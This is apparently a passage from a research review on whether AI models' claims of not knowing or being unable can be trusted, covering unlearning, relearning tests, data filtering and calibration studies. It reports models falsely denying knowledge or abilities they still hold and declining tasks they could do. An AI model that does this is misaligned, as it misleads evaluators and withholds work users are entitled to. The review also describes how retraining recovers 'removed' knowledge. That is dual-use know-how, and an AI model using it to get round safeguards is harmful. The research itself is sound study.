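After this training, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Eldan and Russinovich measured its knowledge with a Familiarity score based on 300 such completions. Details unique to the books count five times as much towards the score as typical themes such as wizards. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks hardly changed. Eldan and Russinovich warned that such tests might miss knowledge that other methods could extract, and they released the model so that outsiders could try to extract it.

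Outsiders soon found odd answers. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) gives an example in which the model answered that there was no book series called "Harry Potter". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives another in which it answered correctly when asked in Russian who Harry Potter is.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not generally bring the knowledge back, so the Russian answer about Harry Potter may not be typical. But they suspected that the Familiarity score overstated the method's success, because a model can get a high score only by using Harry Potter terms, which the training had taught it to avoid. The unlearned model did better than the original on trivia questions with short answers,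 and only a little worse on questions with two options. A classifier that used the model's internal activity identified the right answers to the easy questions as accurately as it did for the original model.

The equivalence assumption fails here in a new way, because the training changed how the model continued a story much more than how it answered a quiz. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a similar result with other unlearning methods and an invented author from Kuwait City. The unlearned model avoided the usual sentence for giving the author's name. But when the prompt contained that sentence up to the name, the model usually supplied the name, so the training had mostly suppressed the phrasing and left the fact.

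Lynch and colleagues also retrained the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, which brought its Familiarity close to the original model's. This result is harder to interpret because the sentences may have brought back knowledge the model still had or taught it about Harry Potter again.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates these possibilities. It works like this:

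1. *Choose independent facts.* Knowing some of them must not help anyone guess the others. Two of their examples are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980.
2. *Unlearn all of them.*
3. *Retrain on most of them.* The researchers divided the facts into five groups of 157 and trained the unlearned model on the right answers to four groups.
4. *Test the fifth group.* The questions are multiple choice with four options.

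Suppose the retraining data includes the year Pac-Man was released but not the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, 1975. The model can't work out the second date from the first. If the retrained model reliably gets held-out dates like 1975 right, the unlearning must have hidden them in its weights without removing them. Retraining on Pac-Man can help because the unlearning probably taught the model a general habit of not producing such facts, which the retraining reverses.

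Deeb and Roger define complete removal in terms of a question that nobody could answer by guessing. If the correct answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from random variation. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they estimate it from the held-out facts:

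recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Since both models get the retraining, practice with the question format can't explain a high rate.

Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One pushes the model away from the correct text, another trains it on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disrupts its internal activity when the subject comes up. For facts learned in pre-training, retraining had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent with every method, as long as the unlearning had not done much damage to the model's other knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one series of tests, retraining recovered most of the removed dates even though RMU had severely damaged the model's performance on the material it was supposed to keep.

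The 88 percent recovery rate is a share of the original model's accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 percent, the recovered score would be about 70 percent. Random guessing gives 25 percent, so about 83 percent of the original model's advantage over guessing would have come back. That is slightly lower than 88 percent, but most of the knowledge still survived.

Two further experiments show that the test can give either result. In the first, the researchers retrained a model on invented people's birthdays that it had never seen. Its best score on the birthdays of held-out people was 31.2 percent, not far above chance, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them. In the second, they built a model that certainly still held the facts by training birthdays into the first half of its layers and then doing the unlearning only in the second half. Its score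 on those birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent.

The exception was a set of birthdays that they had fine-tuned into the model shortly before removing them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, little better than guessing. They suspect that facts added late are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. Many studies of unlearning use invented facts of this kind, so their results may overstate how well unlearning removes facts learned in pre-training. The result also depended on the details of the list. An earlier version accidentally repeated some names with different dates, and with that version the retraining had seemed to recover the facts.

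A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some might not uncover the rest.

### Newer methods and the same weakness

Later work mostly confirms the result. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used unlearning methods that had reduced accuracy to zero. After retraining on a tenth of the removed facts, one model scored over 60 percent on the others. Most of the models also recovered some knowledge after retraining on harmless, unrelated text. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) had also found this kind of recovery. It is even stronger evidence that the knowledge remained than recovery of the held-out facts, since unrelated text could hardly have taught the model the answers.

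Retraining may not be necessary to recover the information. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps often recovered more than direct ones. For example, a test might ask where a book's author was born instead of who wrote it. So a model can deny knowing a fact and still use it to answer another question.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to a newer method called MCU. Among models that were about equally inaccurate after unlearning, those trained with MCU recovered less accuracy. The 88 percent figure therefore applies to the methods of 2024, and other methods may leave less knowledge behind. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that retraining raised accuracy by 27 to 30 percentage points in models that had unlearned with RMU or a variant of it. It also warns that a model may seem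 to resist retraining only because the unlearning has damaged it so badly that it can't do much of anything.

### Facts that a model never read

Developers can also keep the material out of a model by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove certain specialised biology. Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

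The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with a public multiple-choice benchmark, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

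The researchers then trained the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a subject, but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biology. The text did not contain the missing facts, so retraining could only have uncovered facts that a model already held, and the filtered models had none to uncover.

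These models had no assistant training, so O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge rather than their statements about it. Still, if a developer trained such a model to answer questions and it said that it didn't know this subject, an evaluator would have unusually good reason to believe it.

But the model might still be able to do the task. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore correctly say that it doesn't know something and still give the answer, so the necessity assumption fails. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering stopped the models from using the abstract this way, but no safeguard withstood further training combined with supplied information.

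The evidence is also limited because the models were small and not especially capable, and the tests used multiple-choice questions or versions of them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for tendencies such as using toxic language.

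### Teaching "I don't know" along with forgetting

An unlearned model that makes up answers will mislead its users, so many researchers now want it to admit that it lacks the information. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, call an unlearned model honest only if it has really lost the knowledge, says so, and keeps saying so when asked again. None of the nine existing methods they tested met this standard. A model trained with one of these methods to say "I don't know" often did so, but it still chose many of the right answers in a multiple-choice test.

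They also asked a follow-up question whenever a model declined to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions it declined.

| Training | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

BLUR also disrupts a model's internal activity, while Gu and colleagues' ReVa pushes that activity towards the pattern a model shows when it declines a question. Ordinary "I don't know" training at first produced about as many denials as ReVa, but the model dropped nearly three fifths of them after one follow-up. This doesn't mean it knew the answers, because RMU had already greatly reduced its accuracy and a model that drops a denial may make something up. Similarly, when a prompt pressed Claude Fable 5.2 to identify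 reviewers, it mostly added wrong names.

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option in a multiple-choice test was even less informative. Some unlearned models chose the fifth option very often, but they chose it about as often when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with "I like the weather in California." When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, one of these models chose "I don't know" 19 percent of the time and the weather sentence 18 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from random choice.

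In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models separately to forget information and to say that they didn't have it. The models answered questions about invented people, who each had a portrait and a biography. One part of the training made the removed answer, such as the name "Jasper Norwood", less probable. Another taught the model to say that the information was unavailable, and a third preserved its other knowledge. The researchers left out one part at a time and had the models choose one of four answers.

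| Version of the training | Right in a forced choice | Quality of refusals, out of 5 | Refused questions it should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 15.8% | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| Without suppressing the answer | 50.0% | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| Without teaching refusal | 58.3% | 1.1 | 0.0% |
| Without preserving other knowledge | 8.3% | 5.0 | 100% |

The first two versions refused almost equally well, so a user would have trouble telling them apart from their replies. But when they had to choose an answer, one was right half the time and the other did worse than chance. More surprisingly, the third row shows that suppressing the answer without teaching refusal left the model right 58 percent of the time, so suppression did not work well alone.

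A score below the 25 percent expected by chance can also reveal facts, because someone could rule out whichever answer the model chooses. Chen and colleagues found that, with the full method, ruling out the model's first choice and guessing among the rest would be right 28 percent of the time, close to chance. But they had used fine-tuning to teach the models about the invented people, and Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove facts learned this way much more easily than facts learned in pre-training.

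### Can a trained denial be sincere?

The Llama 2 model's denial that it had heard of Hagrid was insincere, because its prompt told it to pretend. The sincerity of such a denial is harder to judge when the model's weights have changed and its prompt contains no such instruction.

An evaluator can learn very little from the wording of the denial. Zeng et al. (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, had another model write 1,000 versions of "I don't know" and assigned them to questions at random. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also uses a set of stock replies, one of which is "That's not information I've been programmed to know." If the trainer picks the reply at random, an evaluator can't infer why the model isn't answering from whether it says "I don't have that information" or "I can't answer."

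A statement produced by training can still be sincere. People also learn from others when to say "I don't know". If a model has lost a fact, and its other answers are consistent with that loss, its denial that it knows the fact can match the evidence even though a trainer supplied the words.

A model that denies knowing a name and then picks it from a list is a less clear case. Its choice is evidence of what it takes to be true about the person in the portrait, but not necessarily of what it takes to be true about its own knowledge, so the choice alone does not show that the denial is insincere. Kate sincerely thought that she was guessing when she wrote the right date in her history exam. If the model would also bet very little on its choice, it may be better described as sincere but wrong about itself, in which case the self-knowledge assumption would fail rather than the sincerity assumption.

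An evaluator could test whether the model's denial depends on the missing knowledge, as Lindsey's grounding condition for introspection requires, or only on the subject of the question. The evaluator would teach the fact back to the model in a different form, using an invented person so that no harm could result, and confirm with a forced choice that the model had learned it. If the model still said "I don't know" when asked directly, it would probably be following a learned rule about the subject.

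Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, try to build this kind of dependence into the system. They calculate a quantity called free energy from the scores z that the model gives to every token v in its vocabulary:

E = −T × log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ ÷ T)

T is a constant that controls how much the highest scores dominate. Low energy suggests that the model has a confident answer, and high energy suggests that it does not. Training raises the energy for material the model is meant to forget, and the system refuses when the energy passes a threshold. The refusal therefore depends on something inside the model, which is better than relying on a list of forbidden subjects. But the training raises the energy directly, so a high value shows that the training worked, not necessarily that the model has lost the fact.

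A trained denial can also unintentionally show outsiders what a developer wanted a model to forget. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) count "I don't know" among the refusals that can reveal this.

### Did the retraining reveal the ability or teach it?

Suppose an unlearned model says it doesn't know when Juan Carlos became king, and no prompt gets it to give the year. After retraining on other dates, it answers 1975. Was the model already capable of giving the year before it was retrained?

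One answer is that the model could already give the year before it was retrained. The retraining data did not include the year, and Deeb and Roger's experiment with unseen birthdays shows that a model without the facts would have done little better than guessing. The knowledge must therefore have come from pre-training. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the retraining may have changed only whether the model tried.

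The other view is that the model could not answer before it was retrained. No prompt produced the answer then, and the model that produces it now has different weights. A system can also contain information without being able to use it, as the patient LF's skin responses to faces showed. Similarly, a pianist with a broken wrist still knows the sonata but cannot play it.

The first answer seems right about the information, and the second about what the unlearned model could do as it stood. Which matters more depends on who can change the weights. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with modest resources can retrain the model, so its denial is weak evidence of what people will be able to do with it. If users can only send it prompts, the denial may be a good guide, provided that indirect questions also fail. Neither answer is in doubt for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, because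 any knowledge they had of the missing subject after training on 300 million tokens about it came from those tokens.

It is harder to test whether a model has lost a skill than whether it has forgotten a fact. Deeb and Roger point out that an ability such as programming is hard to divide into independent parts, because practice on some programs helps with others. If a model says that it can't program and then programs well after retraining, the main evidence about whether it had kept the skill is how quickly it improved. But they note that there is no reliable baseline for how quickly a model should learn something it never knew, so even a model that improves quickly could be learning the skill for the first time.

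## Models asked in advance whether they can do a task

An evaluator can test a model's claim that it can't program by asking it to write a program. Several recent studies run this kind of test on a large scale. They ask a model whether it can do a task or knows an answer, and have it attempt the task or question in a separate conversation. Most of the researchers were looking for overconfidence, meaning tasks that a model says it can do and then fails. But an evaluator who has just read "I can't do that" needs to know how often models can do the tasks they say they can't do. Few studies report that rate, though some publish enough data to calculate it.

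### Predicting success at programming

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted the same tasks. When asking for each estimate as a percentage, the researchers told the models not to solve the task yet and warned that failing it later would be "a very costly mistake". They switched off reasoning so that the models could not work out a solution before giving an estimate.

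They used two measures. *Overconfidence* is the average estimate minus the share of tasks the model solves. *Discrimination* is how well the estimates separate the tasks it solves from the ones it fails. The measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives these estimates:

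| Task | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Solved |
| B | 80% | Solved |
| C | 90% | Failed |
| D | 70% | Failed |

The average estimate is 84 percent and the model solves half the tasks, so it is overconfident by 34 points. In three of the four possible pairings of a solved task with a failed one, the solved task has the higher estimate, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 34 points from every estimate would remove the overconfidence without changing the AUROC. If the model says "I can't do this" whenever its estimate falls below a threshold of 75 percent, it disclaims only D, which it does fail. But no threshold makes it disclaim both failed tasks without also disclaiming B, which it can do.

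Every model was overconfident. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their estimates were better than chance at separating tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones, and no better at telling these tasks apart. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

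### Turning down risky work

Barkan and colleagues then offered the models paid work. Each contract was a programming task that earned the model a dollar if it succeeded and cost it a dollar if it failed. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it had accepted. Each model went through 512 series of nine contracts, with its earlier decisions and results in the series still in view. The researchers drew on 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, and the series covered every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts were within a model's ability. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

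GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident and far more selective, accepting about half of what it was offered by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. These gains came mostly from declining more often, since the models became only slightly better, if at all, at telling which tasks they could do. Even after failing repeatedly, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

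The study does not report how many of the declined contracts a model could have completed. But because half of all contracts were within its ability, the share follows from two other quantities:

share of declined contracts it could have done = ½ − average profit per contract ÷ (2 × share declined)

If a model declines half the contracts, the share of the declined work it could have done is 50 percent minus one percentage point for each cent of its average profit per contract. For example, such a model with an average profit of 20 cents could have done 30 percent of the work it turned down.

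Declining a contract is also not quite the same as saying "I can't." Nearly all of a model's decisions fit a simple rule of accepting when its estimate was above a threshold and declining when it was below. This is some evidence that the estimates were sincere, since they matched what the model went on to do. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

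Here w is the model's profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on that profit, inferred from its choices. If losing a dollar matters twice as much as winning one, the threshold is two thirds. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, so they sometimes turned down work they estimated they would probably complete.

The last experiment used 499 longer tasks, each of which was to fix a fault in a real software project. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each make up to 70 tool calls, and after every call they gave a new estimate of their chance of success. Reasoning could stay on, because these tasks are too long to solve before the first estimate. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of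 the ten were significantly better at telling the tasks they solved from those they failed after submitting their work than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

### "Do you know the answer?"

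For factual questions, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) do report the relevant share in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model each trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked only whether it knew the answer, yes or no. The table gives some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the factor by which a "no" multiplies the odds that the model will get the question wrong.

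| Model | Right overall | Said it did not know | Right when it had said so | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 7.4% | 54.0% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 3.7% | 77.0% | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 17.8% | 81.8% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 35.7% | 81.8% | 33.5% | 1.1 |
| The same, after training | 51.2% | 48.6% | 31.1% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 53.7% | 85.4% | 52.4% | 1.1 |
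| The same, after training | 55.6% | 41.9% | 35.6% | 2.3 |

When one of the three commercial models said it didn't know an answer, it got the question right more often than not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know the answers to nearly a fifth of the questions, then answered four in five of those correctly. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because the models had to supply the answers themselves. Some of the denials may still have been reasonable, since people who are 80 percent sure of an answer might well say they don't know it. But an evaluator who assumed that a model couldn't answer the questions it said it didn't know would have been wrong about most of them.

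The untrained Qwen and Llama models said they did not know most of the answers, but these statements gave almost no information about which questions they could answer correctly. Llama was right on 52.4 percent of the questions it said it could not answer and 53.7 percent of all the questions.

Park and colleagues trained the small models with an *evolution strategy*. At each step, they made many copies of a model with slightly different random changes to the weights, scored every copy on both prompts, and moved the model towards the copies that scored best. A copy got one point for a right answer and one for a correct "yes" or "no" about whether it knew. If they had rewarded only the second, a copy could have earned full marks by answering everything wrongly and always saying "no". With both rewards, replacing a right answer with a wrong one can't raise a copy's score.

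The training made the models' denials more than twice as informative, and it seems to have taught them more than how to recognise familiar names. The researchers taught a smaller Qwen model facts about invented events, then gave it the same training using only ordinary trivia. Its "yes" and "no" answers about the invented events became better predictors of what it could answer, although it had never practised saying whether it knew those facts.

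The findings above concern short factual questions. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, finds that models' assessments of their own knowledge differ between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

### The same words from a model that knows more

Claude Sonnet 4.5's denials were more informative than the untrained Qwen model's, even though Claude was right on 82 percent of the questions it had said it could not answer and Qwen on only 33 percent. Claude's figure was high because it got so few questions wrong overall.

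An example with illustrative numbers shows how this works. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 30 percent of the questions whose answers it lacks and to 5 percent of those whose answers it has. If m is the share of questions whose answers are missing, then

chance that the answer is missing, given "I don't know" = 0.30 × m ÷ (0.30 × m + 0.05 × (1 − m))

With 2,000 questions, the counts are:

| | Half the answers missing | 5% of the answers missing |
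|---|---|---|
| Answers missing | 1,000 | 100 |
| "I don't know" to these | 300 | 30 |
| Answers present | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| "I don't know" to these | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a disclaimed answer is missing | 300 ÷ 350 = 86% | 30 ÷ 125 = 24% |

The model behaves the same way in both columns, and its "I don't know" raises the odds that the answer is absent sixfold. But in the second column those odds start at 1 to 19, so they rise only to 6 to 19, or just under 1 to 3. As a model stores more answers, it has fewer gaps to report and more stored answers that it can mistakenly deny having, so false denials make up a growing share of its denials.

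The second column better fits the strongest models on encyclopedia facts, since they had stored 95 to 98 percent of the ones Calderon and colleagues tested. The real rates can also be close to the illustrative ones. In Park and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 said it didn't know on about 23 percent of the questions it got wrong and 5 percent of those it got right. It got 15 percent wrong overall, so when it said it didn't know, there was a 46 percent chance that its answer was wrong. The chance that it hadn't stored the fact at all was probably lower, because models often fail to produce facts they have stored.

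How often a model lacks the answer depends on the questions as well as the model. Even a very strong model will lack most answers about unpublished records or unsolved problems, so "I don't know" is good evidence that it lacks the answer to such a question. The reply is weakest as evidence when the question covers material the model has probably learned.

A stronger model could also offset this by disclaiming fewer of the answers it has. The model in the example would have to disclaim one stored answer in 380, instead of one in 20, to keep the figure at 86 percent when only 5 percent of answers are missing.

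### When the missing information was in a document

Models can reach that standard when the information, if available, would be in the prompt. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models short invented documents with one value blacked out and asked for that value. The models declined to answer 96.6 percent of the time. When the researchers restored the value, the models gave it correctly 99.2 percent of the time, so they declined at most 0.8 percent of the time. Declining therefore multiplied the odds that the value was missing by more than 100, compared with three to five for the commercial models' denials about trivia. A model can search a document in its prompt, but apparently has no equally reliable way to check what it has learned.

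These documents were part of a larger test of what Şenol and colleagues call epistemic honesty. A quarter of its 3,000 questions are about the documents. The rest are about invented people and things, events after a model's training data ended, and obscure but real facts. Models score higher for abstaining or hedging, avoiding flat falsehoods, and stating confidence that matches their accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. GPT-5.4 mini came twelfth out of 14 even though it had found every value in the restored documents, so poor reading does not explain its low score.

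Except for the questions about documents, the test does not show how often a model that said "I don't know" could have answered. Invented people have no real biography, so "I don't know" is always the right response to questions about them. The questions about obscure facts do have answers, but the researchers did not press a model for one after it abstained.

Models were also asked for their confidence and told to report zero if they had given no answer. Some reported zero after only 7 percent of their abstentions, and others after as many as 80 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet often gave figures of 95 to 98 percent instead, probably meaning that they were confident in their decision to abstain. Someone who read such a figure as the chance that the model knew the answer would conclude nearly the opposite of the truth.

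### One score for two kinds of mistake

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, used much harder questions than trivia. They took 453, mostly at expert level, from the tests GPQA-Diamond and HLE. A model answered each one and then, in a separate dialogue, said yes or no to whether it could answer it. Its score is the share of questions on which the two agreed:

score = (right and "yes" + wrong and "no") ÷ all questions

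This formula combines the two kinds of mistake into one score. Suppose two models each answer 30 questions out of 100 correctly. The first says "no" to 50 of the 70 it gets wrong and "yes" to the rest. The second says "no" to all 70 and also to 20 that it gets right. Both score 80 percent, but the first could answer none of the questions it said "no" to, while the second could answer 22 percent of them. A model that always said "no" would score 70 percent without any ability to predict which questions it could answer. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the questions a model said "no" to it got right, and the combined score is not enough to calculate that figure.

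Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every training problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science problem if at least three did. In the reinforcement learning version, the model earned a point for each choice that matched this classification and lost one for each that didn't.

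The researchers tested the models' abilities again after this training, because learning to judge an ability can change it. Fine-tuning on the bare labels "solve" and "delegate" cut performance to an average of 34 percent of its original level in mathematics and 20 percent in science. A model trained this way might say that it can't solve a problem and be right only because the training damaged its ability. Reinforcement learning left performance about the same and usually produced better choices.

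Yang and colleagues' main results do not include the share of delegated problems that a model could have solved, but for one model it can be calculated from other figures. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4 percent of the mathematics problems and was able to solve 81.8 percent. Although these totals nearly match, only 79.0 percent of its individual choices were right. Together, the figures imply that out of every 100 problems it delegated about 18 and could have solved about 10 of those, or 58 percent. The standard for being able to solve a problem, one success in five attempts, is generous, and a stricter one would lower this figure. With reinforcement learning, the same model made the right choice 87.8 percent of the time.

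### Does an admission count for more from an overconfident speaker?

Models tend to claim too much, which is an argument for believing them when they admit ignorance. Similarly, a colleague who volunteers for everything says a job is beyond her only when the signs are overwhelming, so her admission is more informative than one from someone who doubts himself about every kind of job.

GPT-5.2 was more overconfident than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but when it said it did not know an answer, that was stronger evidence that it would get the question wrong. Park and colleagues measured how well each model's "yes" and "no" separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong, using d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. The scores were almost equal, at 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude. But GPT-5.2 claimed to know the answers to 77 percent of the questions it got wrong,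 compared with 52 percent for Claude. GPT-5.2 said "no" less often, and each "no" multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 4.9, compared with 3.0 for Claude. If both models got 10 percent of a set of questions wrong, a "no" would raise the chance of a wrong answer to 35 percent for GPT-5.2 and 25 percent for Claude.

Even so, GPT-5.2 would correctly answer most of the questions it said it could not answer. Gemini 3 Flash said this least often of the three models, but its d′ was only 0.68, and its denials were less informative than GPT-5.2's.

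In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), models rarely admitted that a question was beyond them, and their admissions were nearly useless. The researchers collected 650 questions that were difficult because a necessary document was missing, the wording was ambiguous, or the question was beyond the model even with the right documents. The model had to choose between searching for more documents, asking the user to clarify, and reasoning step by step. Liu and colleagues treated the last choice as the model recognising a limit of its own ability.

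| Model | Limits it recognised | Right when it blamed its ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 28% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 14% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10% | 31% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 2% | 22% |

The model's lack of ability was the real problem in 30 out of every 130 questions, or 23 percent. Llama 3 almost never gave this as the problem, and when it did, it was right about as often as if it had picked questions at random. The models mostly gave the user's wording as the problem. In one example, a clear question about yoga classes in New York came with an irrelevant document about London, and a model might reply, "Did you mean London?"

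This is an imperfect test of the argument. Deciding to reason step by step is very different from saying "I can't", the models are from 2024 or earlier, and Llama's 22 percent is based on only about a dozen choices. But it shows that an overconfident speaker's rare admission deserves extra weight only if the speaker can tell, at least roughly, which tasks are too hard.

### False denials of ability

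An assistant may also deny a whole kind of ability, for example by saying that it can't view images when the user has attached one and the system can process it. The developer can easily confirm this mistake, because they know which tools and inputs are connected. A model can easily make it, because it learns about AI assistants partly from text about older ones that lacked these features. The same model may also run in one product with image input and in another without it, so the denial may be correct in only one of them.

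*Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) comes closest to counting such mistakes. Five models each wrote tasks they considered feasible and tasks they considered infeasible, with a reason for each infeasible one. The researchers then gave each model 400 of each kind, and it could either answer a task or declare it infeasible.

The published scores imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on to answer about 2 percent of the tasks it had called infeasible, Gemini 1.5 Flash about 10 percent, and GPT-4o mini more than 20 percent. Not all of these were false denials. Some tasks were infeasible because they lacked context or were too vague, and a model that answers such a task may be making something up. The researchers checked only whether the models answered, not how good the answers were.

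One group of tasks bears more directly on ability, namely those the models had called infeasible because they required expertise the model lacked, needed too much computation, or made no sense. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large later answered almost none of these. Models much more often made the opposite mistake of writing a task they considered feasible and then saying they couldn't do it. Their judgments that tasks were infeasible were therefore more consistent, but that doesn't show the judgments were correct, because a model that wrongly believes it can't do a task could also decline it both times.

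In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest one way mistakes about tools could arise. They asked four open models whether a request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change anything in the outside world. Booking a flight, for instance, changes something, while looking up a footballer's current club only requires outside information. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity got all three answers right for 92 to 95 percent of requests. The models did substantially worse when they answered in words.

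That comparison favours the classifiers, which were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had only four examples of an unfamiliar scheme. It also covers only what a request needs, not whether the model has it. But it suggests that a model's statements about using tools can be less accurate than the information it has available. If an assistant says it can't view images, the evaluator should attach one anyway and ask what is in it.

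## How capability evaluations count "I don't know"

Most capability evaluations don't follow up an "I don't know." A program or another language model grades the replies, sometimes thousands of them, and a scoring rule turns each grade into a number. That rule determines how much an "I don't know" lowers a model's score, and someone who sees only the final score may not know the rule.

### One hundred answers, scored five ways

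Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 factual questions right and 15 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 25. An evaluator then tells the same model to always give its best guess. With the same knowledge as before, the model repeats its first 75 answers, guesses at the other 25 and gets five of those right.

| Scoring rule | With 25 abstentions | Always guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Count abstentions as wrong | 60% | 65% |
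| Drop abstentions | 80% | 65% |
| Combine the two rules above | 69% | 65% |
| Subtract 1 point for each wrong answer | 45 | 30 |
| Subtract 9 points for each wrong answer | −75 | −250 |

The first rule is ordinary accuracy, the only one under which guessing helped. The second divides the 60 right answers by the 75 attempts. It rewards extreme caution, since a model that answered one question correctly and abstained on the other 99 would score 100 percent. Calderon and colleagues' grader used this rule when it left "I don't know" out of a question's grade.

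SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It reports the first two scores and combines them in a third, their harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × correct answers ÷ (questions attempted + all questions)

In the first run, the combined score is 120 ÷ 175, or about 69 percent. One more guess raises the score only if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, or about 34 percent here. The model's guesses were right 20 percent of the time, so they lowered the score.

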